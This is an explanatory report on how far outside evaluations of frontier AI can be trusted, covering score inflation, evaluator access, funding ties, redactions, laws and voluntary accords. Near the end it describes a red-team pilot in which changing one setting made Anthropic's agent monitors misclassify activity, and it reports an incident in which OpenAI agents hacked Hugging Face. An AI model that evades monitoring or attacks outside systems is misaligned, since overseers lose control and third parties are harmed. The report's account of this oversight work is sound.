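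Epoch's comparison was also unlikely to detect mild inflation. Its standard errors are about what the simple formula gives for 198 questions, so they mostly reflect which questions were chosen. But GPQA-Diamond's questions are fixed, so a paired, question-by-question comparison could have detected much smaller differences. The results rule out inflation of 10 points in any of these scores, but not inflation of two points.

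GPQA-Diamond is also particularly easy to reproduce, because its setup is simple and models don't need tools for it. A match between a developer's score and an outside run on this test is weak evidence that their scores would match on programming or research tasks, where the choice of harness can change a score by more than 10%. The comparison also includes only one model per company, so it can't show how accurately each company reports in general.

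### Accurate scores and exaggerated claims

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does some of the most careful outside checks. Its evaluations of two Chinese models show that a developer can report a score correctly and still make the model seem better than it is.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. By the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier, but by CAISI's benchmarks it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

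The disagreement came from the choice of tests. In CAISI's runs, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond against 91% for Opus 4.6, and it was slightly ahead on three school mathematics tests. It was much further behind on two tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. It scored 46% against 63% for Opus on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps its questions private.

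DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks on which its model did well. The model may also have memorised public benchmark questions from its training data, even if DeepSeek didn't intend to cheat. CAISI's results don't show how much each of these contributed. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked them after seeing the results to make DeepSeek look bad. However, it is an American agency comparing American models with a Chinese one. Its results are also harder to check because outsiders can't rerun private tests such as PortBench, whose questions are kept secret so that models can't memorise them.

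CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about another Chinese model. CAISI again reproduced the developer's scores, this time on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. It also agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out. Z.ai had gone further and placed the model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points) and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% (standard error 4.0 points). Combining the two errors gives a standard error of 6.0 points for the difference, so the 19-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors. However, Z.ai's claim was about standard coding benchmarks, which don't include PortBench.

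CAISI had to follow Z.ai's instructions closely to get comparable results in mathematics. Z.ai supplies a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator who hadn't seen that prompt could have accused Z.ai of inflating its results. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests that differences in the harness and in how much text each model may produce could explain this. So a developer whose score on that test is a few points above CAISI's hasn't necessarily exaggerated.

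### Looking for an average rate of inflation

These cases can't show how much developers inflate their scores on average. Estimating that would require results from both developers and outside evaluators on many models and benchmarks. The most promising source is *Every Eval Ever*, a public collection of evaluation results that Batzner and colleagues built around a common format. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, gathered from 31 reporting formats. Each record can contain the model version, the settings, the metric and the answers to individual questions, and has a field for whether the evaluator was the developer. The contributors keep conflicting scores instead of choosing between them, so both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU results are in the collection.

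The paper does not estimate score inflation, and gaps in the data help explain why. Averaged across formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, and 98% of all results omit the company or service that ran the model. The collection also depends on volunteers, and five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently listed models.

In Evaluation Cards, which uses the same database, Reuel, Chim and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported on the same model and metric. In 94 of them, or 52%, the scores differed by more than 5%. Chance could explain some of these differences, since two more right answers on a 30-question mathematics test add nearly seven points. The figures also don't show which organisation reported the higher score, and some of the disagreements may be between two outside organisations.

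A comparison hosted by SPAR, a research fellowship programme in AI safety, found that self-reported scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones. It found no statistically significant difference in this gap between American and Chinese companies, which doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The project drew on a collection of independent tests, a collection of developers' claims, and a third that mixed the two. It used language models to match entries for the same model and benchmark.

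The 5.0 figure isn't reliable enough to apply to other scores. SPAR's methodology page gives an example in which the developer's score was 0.2 points higher and calls this typical of the average, which contradicts the headline figure. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data. The project's audit found 27 problems with the method, including bias in the selection of model versions. The project's lowest grade of match also includes pairs of tests with openly different methods. If those pairs contributed to the average, part of the 5.0-point gap may come from developers using better harnesses.

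There appears to be no unbiased estimate of how much developers inflate their scores. The best-known discrepancies are a poor substitute because journalists cover large gaps, such as the 15 points between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores, and ignore small ones, such as the 0.2 points between DeepSeek's and Epoch's. The available comparisons may also understate inflation, because outsiders mostly test popular models, and companies that expect their scores to be checked have more reason to get them right.

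A sound estimate would start with a random sample of scores from release reports. An outside group would run each test twice on the released model, first with the developer's exact settings and then with a standard set-up. The difference between the published score and the first run would measure errors and false reporting, and the difference between the two runs would measure how much the developer gained from favourable settings. Developers would have to disclose their settings, and someone would have to pay for the computing. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not including the much more expensive tests of models working as agents.

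## Checking the outside evaluator: access, time, money and control over publication

An outside evaluation can correct a developer's score, as Epoch's did for o3, but readers should check outside results too. Even an evaluator with no wish to flatter the developer can mislead readers if it had only a few days with the model, or if the developer removed the most important evidence from the evaluator's report. Money and job prospects can also influence evaluators' judgement without their noticing.

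### The model, the time and the access

Readers need to know which version of the model the evaluator tested and whether its safeguards were on. Developers often add filters that block dangerous requests, and an evaluator may ask for a version without them to find out what the model can do. A high score on that version shows that the model has a dangerous ability, but not that the public can use it. If the filters were on, a low score shows only that the evaluator didn't get past them in the time it had. If the developer changes the model or the filters before release, neither result necessarily applies to the product.

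Outside evaluators often have very little time to test a model before release. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, and disclosed that at least 20 business days are often necessary under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. NPR quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, as saying that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

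A short test is weaker evidence when it finds nothing than when it finds a problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000, an evaluator who runs 500 conversations has a 61% chance of seeing none (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), and would need about 3,000 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%. But a single dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, even if the evaluator found it in the first hour.

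Testing a model from outside can't answer some questions, such as whether the developer's staff monitor the models they use internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most third-party evaluations of leading models haven't included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it difficult to judge the developers' internal safeguards.

Even evaluators with internal access may have too little time to use it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators initially had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents,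 which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Their report revealed a lot about the scale of the attack, but it can't do much to assure readers that OpenAI's agents did nothing else, because people had read only part of the records. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

### Who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examined 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The other 32% is about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The paper also traced who funded the evaluators. The same outside evaluators recur in different developers' cards, and developers fund some of them. The rest of the funding also comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected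 by chance.

Concentration makes the outside evidence less varied than it looks, though it doesn't prove bias. If five developers cite the same evaluator, any blind spot in its methods affects all five system cards. The study could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some ties.

Readers can miss financial ties if they look only for payments from companies. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received no revenue from AI developers in 2025, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The policy rules out funding that gives a donor editorial control, but Transluce would still lose more than a third of its income if those donors stopped giving.

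Epoch AI, which compared eight companies' scores and found little exaggeration, has worked for one of them, Google DeepMind. Epoch's *support us* page lists model evaluations for the company in 2025 and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026. Epoch says the list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. There is no sign that this work affected the comparison, but readers who rely on Epoch to check Google should know about it.

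METR has a stated rule against accepting payment from AI companies, so OpenAI paid it nothing for its review of the Hugging Face incident. METR still depended on OpenAI for access to the records, so refusing payment removes only one source of influence.

Some proposals would stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and missed or ignored its fraud. They want leading AI companies to pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the evaluators. They calculate that if each company contributed 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, the largest would pay about $10 million to $50 million. The Federation of American Scientists'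 *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators.

A common fund would make it harder for a developer to reward a favourable evaluator. But evaluators as a group would still rely on the industry's money, and each developer would still control access to its unreleased models.

### Jobs, shares and personal ties

Evaluators often hire people from AI companies because few others have the skills. Koivula and Tlaie point out that these recruits may own shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are evaluating. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

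A ban on all such ties might leave too few qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. It is more practical for evaluators to disclose the ties and keep people with the most serious conflicts of interest off a project.

The AEF-1 checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the standard, points out that someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He also cites Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose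 it as an outside assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman's examples show that the checklist misses ties that people in other professions would disclose, but not that any tie changed a finding. That would be very hard to establish from a published report. The difficulty is a good reason for fuller disclosure, since readers can't judge a conflict they don't know about.

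### Who controls publication

An evaluator may be free to reach any conclusion but not to publish the evidence for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. The most important terms cover what the developer can remove, on what grounds, and whether the evaluator can tell readers that something was removed.

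Apollo Research published unusually specific terms for an assessment at OpenAI that it announced in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

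Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If Apollo found no record of this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo couldn't publish what the engineer had said. It could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would know that evidence was missing, but not whether it concerned a minor or a serious fault.

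Government evaluators have no product to sell, but they can face political pressure over publication. CAISI, the American centre that tested the DeepSeek and Z.ai models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more money and prominence. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

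### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of evaluation organisations, founded and chaired by Transluce, that also wrote AEF-1. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

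1. Independence. Developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Different viewpoints. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree, with each other or with the company's staff.
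3. Transparency. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should let them speak directly to the board and publish their evidence. Any redactions should be temporary, and should protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Protection from retaliation. Developers shouldn't sue evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
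5. Access. Evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable work, and speak to relevant staff one to one.

These conditions are specific enough that some existing arrangements may fail them. Accenture, Anthropic's embedded evaluator, doesn't meet the independence condition if its work promoting Anthropic's tools counts as significant business. Apollo's agreement may not meet the access condition because, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can interview.

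The conditions are weaker on donations and past employment. An organisation that received most of its income from donations by a developer's employees could satisfy the explicit rules if the donations didn't depend on its findings. The general requirement to disclose and mitigate conflicts would still apply, but the letter doesn't define when a tie is too large.

More than 100 people had signed the letter when it came out, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Transluce's *Governance* page now puts the number at more than 200. Many signatories run organisations that evaluate AI or want to, so they would benefit if developers had to give evaluators more access. Some also have ties to the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's twelve members have close links to AI companies through their funding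 and staff. These interests and ties are a reason to have someone else write or enforce the rules, but they aren't an argument against the conditions, most of which would restrict evaluators as well as developers.

### Rating how much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mostly about a single system. At the higher levels, they verify more of the company's statements themselves and examine the organisation as well as its models.

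AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all leading AI systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and take a broader view of its risks. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

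This scale differs from the 0–3 scale for detail, and an evaluation can do well on one but badly on the other. An academic who tests a public model for stereotypes and publishes every question, so readers can repeat the test, may score 3 for detail but learn nothing about how the developer operates. An auditor with months of internal access may be able to justify a high level of assurance but publish so little evidence that readers have to trust the auditor.

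The level also doesn't last indefinitely, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when an important assumption stops being true. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

The proposal's contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, organizations that could gain work if companies adopted it. The levels are more useful as a description of an audit's limits than as a seal of approval, at least until an independent body decides who has reached them.

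### A worked case: METR at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This was a cooperative third-party evaluation, though it studied a company's progress rather than the behaviour of one model.

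The table applies the checks to it. The dates, staffing and number of interviews come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the details of the models from The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

| What to check | METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Models | Mainly unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October 2026, which METR knew only by codenames |
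| Safeguards | Not central, because METR was measuring the pace of research and not the risk of public misuse |
| Time | 12 August to 29 October, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| Access | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, plus about 15 interviews |
| Money | No payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models free |
| Publication | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
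| Staff ties | One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic |

METR had far more time than SecureBio did with Astra. Its staff spent about 27 person-weeks on the project. They could compare what employees told them with internal records, which isn't possible in a black-box test.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed the uncertainty, and wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

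METR's analysis was third-party, but much of its data came from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for its unreleased models, and METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR also reported that Anthropic employees thought the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews. Errors in a developer's data can affect the results even when an outside organisation analyses the data independently.

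The largest limitation was Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much evidence is missing, though they can't use it to check the estimate.

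Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. Both reasons could fit the exceptions in the Forum's letter, but Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information is broader than the Forum would allow.

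Anthropic's interests are unclear in this case. It was planning to sell shares to the public that month, and faster progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators. The job discussions are a clearer conflict of interest. The answer to the AEF-1 question was "No" because the evaluator didn't yet work for Anthropic. But Bak-Coleman's account of the discussions links to METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have volunteered more than the question required.

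Some evidence suggests that METR could criticise its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion document, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement appeared even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this document too.

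METR's assessment deserves more weight than a statement by Anthropic, because METR saw much of the underlying material and disclosed the main limits on its work. But its estimate of a doubling should count for less than a result others can reproduce, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on the redacted evidence. METR reports that some of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

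### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on a developer's employees who can explain the records and point out what is missing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

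The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the company to remove it.

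According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, OpenAI said that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, who had urged it to keep working with outside researchers.

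Later reporting added detail but didn't settle the dispute. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had been investigating how the news site The Information learned about the design of its Astra model. OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers denied sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI said that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

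Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company can legitimately discipline someone for using an unapproved channel, but it can also enforce such a rule selectively against a critic. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he called for clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable if staff didn't know which conversations could get them fired.

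On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for new assessments with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers had worried that it would instead use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is to examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. But OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments. It is also unclear from the agreements how freely employees will speak once the evaluators arrive.

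### Researchers who test without an invitation

Many outside evaluators have no agreement with the developer. They pay for an account like any other customer, or download an open-weight model. This gives them more freedom in what they test and publish, but less protection if the developer objects.

A test of a model's safeguards can look like an attack on them. For example, to test whether a chatbot will reveal personal data, a researcher has to try to extract some. That may breach the developer's terms of use, and the developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A researcher who expects this may drop the test or choose a less sensitive one, and readers won't know that a result is missing.

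A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who do such research responsibly. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one stops the developer from suspending their accounts for it. Software companies have more experience with this, because many already invite outsiders to report security flaws, pay them for their reports and offer them legal protection. Many speakers at the October 2024 workshop agreed that AI evaluators needed similar protections, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Deborah Raji, who has worked as an auditor, named the lack of protection against retaliation as one barrier auditors face, according to Part 2 of the same series (2024).

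The main objection is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. A developer that sees hundreds of requests for help with a weapon can't easily tell who sent them, and may have good reason to close the account at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* tries to meet this objection with what it calls targeted safe harbours, which would cover only good-faith work by people who follow established practices. Someone would still be liable for any harm.

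That was still a recommendation to policymakers and developers in January 2026. In its letter that September, the Forum asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, but only for embedded evaluators, whom the developer has already chosen to admit. It called for broader access for independent researchers but did not set out comparable protection for them. An academic who tests a public chatbot uninvited would therefore gain little from these protections, even if every developer accepted them.

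## What laws and agreements require of developers and outside evaluators

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to admit outside evaluators and how much to publish, but several laws and agreements now limit that freedom. Some require disclosure, either to the public or to a regulator. A developer can comply fully with a disclosure law without giving any outsider access to its models. Other laws and agreements call for an outside test of the model, or for an audit of whether the company follows its own rules and the law.

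| Instrument | Who it covers | From | What it requires of developers | What must be public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that sign it and have models with "systemic risk" | August 2025 | Outside tests, with two exceptions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | January 2026 | Disclosure | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model |
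| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Disclosure | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Disclosure and an annual audit | As in California, plus the audit report with redactions |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI | January 2027 | Nothing | The state's criteria for approving assessors |
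| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | September 2026 | Outside assessment of safety controls, voluntarily | Nothing |

### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that they must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Those summaries go to an emergency services office, not to the public.

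New York's law differs little from California's. Neither requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

A developer that used no outside evaluators can therefore comply with SB 53 by saying so. That disclosure is still useful to readers, since developers hadn't volunteered such admissions about social impact tests.

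### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

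From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that has 90 days to meet this requirement. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can insist that the auditor read it on site and take no notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

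The audit report has to contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any important departures from the rules
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the people who took part and any conflicts of interest they had

The auditor has to describe its methods, but the developer only has to publish summaries of its own assessments and their results. A report that scores 2 on the 0–3 scale could meet that requirement, because a summary can give a concrete result without the dataset, harness or number of attempts. The developer must publish the summaries in a machine-readable format to help others verify its claims. That would make the summaries easier for a tool like Evaluation Cards to collect, but it wouldn't make the assessments easier to rerun.

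The audit covers the section of the Act that requires the developer to write a framework and follow it, and doesn't repeat the developer's tests. The developer sets its own risk thresholds in that framework. Suppose a company promises to delay a model only if the model gives a novice complete instructions for a weapon in at least half of attempts. If the model does so in 40% of attempts and the company releases it, an auditor could correctly find that the company had followed its framework. Readers would still have to judge for themselves whether the promise was adequate.

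However, the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit does cover the accuracy of some of a developer's claims. The ban doesn't apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith, or to ordinary benchmark scores, such as OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for o3.

Under the Act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act doesn't define the term. The rule clearly seems to exclude an auditor that owns the developer's shares. It is harder to tell whether it excludes ties like Accenture's other business with Anthropic, or the donations that Transluce gets from developers' employees. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor.

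The Illinois Act is the only US law on frontier models that requires a third-party audit. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes it as the only US AI law that does, but a law New York City passed in 2021 requires audits of AI hiring tools. Other governments are considering third-party audits. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state would approve to assess AI. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress have released a discussion draft that would require large developers to hire verification organisations licensed by the federal government.

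### Outside tests under the EU code

Of these instruments, only the EU's code commits developers to outside tests of particular models. Companies sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the code as requiring signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

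A signatory can go without an outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, or if the company looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could let developers skip many third-party evaluations. Under the first, a developer relies on its own assessment to show that a new model is as safe as an older one, so a first-party evaluation can remove the need for a third-party one. Evaluators are also in short supply, and if demand for them grows faster than supply, developers may often have legitimate grounds to use the second exception.

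The code requires signatories to send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Even then they can leave out commercially sensitive details, so European regulators may learn much more than customers do.

### Approving the assessors in California

SB 813 regulates the people who check AI systems instead of the companies that build them. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The agency has to consider each organisation's technical expertise, methods, and management of conflicts of interest. The organisations can accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates, as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

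The law explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before developing or selling an AI system, and Senator McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. The law establishes who may call themselves approved to do third-party evaluations, which is narrower than "establishing independent, third-party evaluations", as the senator, who wrote the bill, describes it.

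Summaries of this law may describe an earlier version, because legislators rewrote it several times. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page marked as verified six days after the governor approved the bill, still describes a state AI commission that the final text doesn't create.

AB 1405, a related California bill, concerns the enrolment of AI auditors with the state. The early 2025 draft that LegiPlex reproduces defines a covered audit as one that another state statute already requires, so a bill with that definition would set up a system for auditors without requiring any new audits.

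### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), it is one page long, and Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

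Each company agrees to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check this, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of independent board members receives both sets of reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

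Those terms are loose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, and that the companies are to develop standards among themselves. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its evaluator's findings, so a company could comply fully while customers learned only that an assessment had taken place. The findings do at least go to a board committee, which can order changes that an outside evaluator can only recommend. The accord also says that turning the commitments into law later may make sense.

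An executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the signed order gives the government 30 days for each review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. If these are calendar days, that is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that are often necessary according to the AEF-1 standard.

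### Embedded evaluators

Neither the accord nor the state laws require a developer to give outsiders the same access as its own staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was "unilaterally committing" to give embedded evaluators this access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar commitment soon afterwards. Amodei promised that Anthropic's arrangement would be ongoing. These are public promises by chief executives. The contracts that follow, such as OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators, determine what the evaluators can see and publish.

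In a March 2026 pilot of this kind of access, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that changing a single setting caused the company's software to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator who could only send questions to the model would have had almost no chance of finding it.

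Outside evaluators may lack full access even when they work on site at a developer. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

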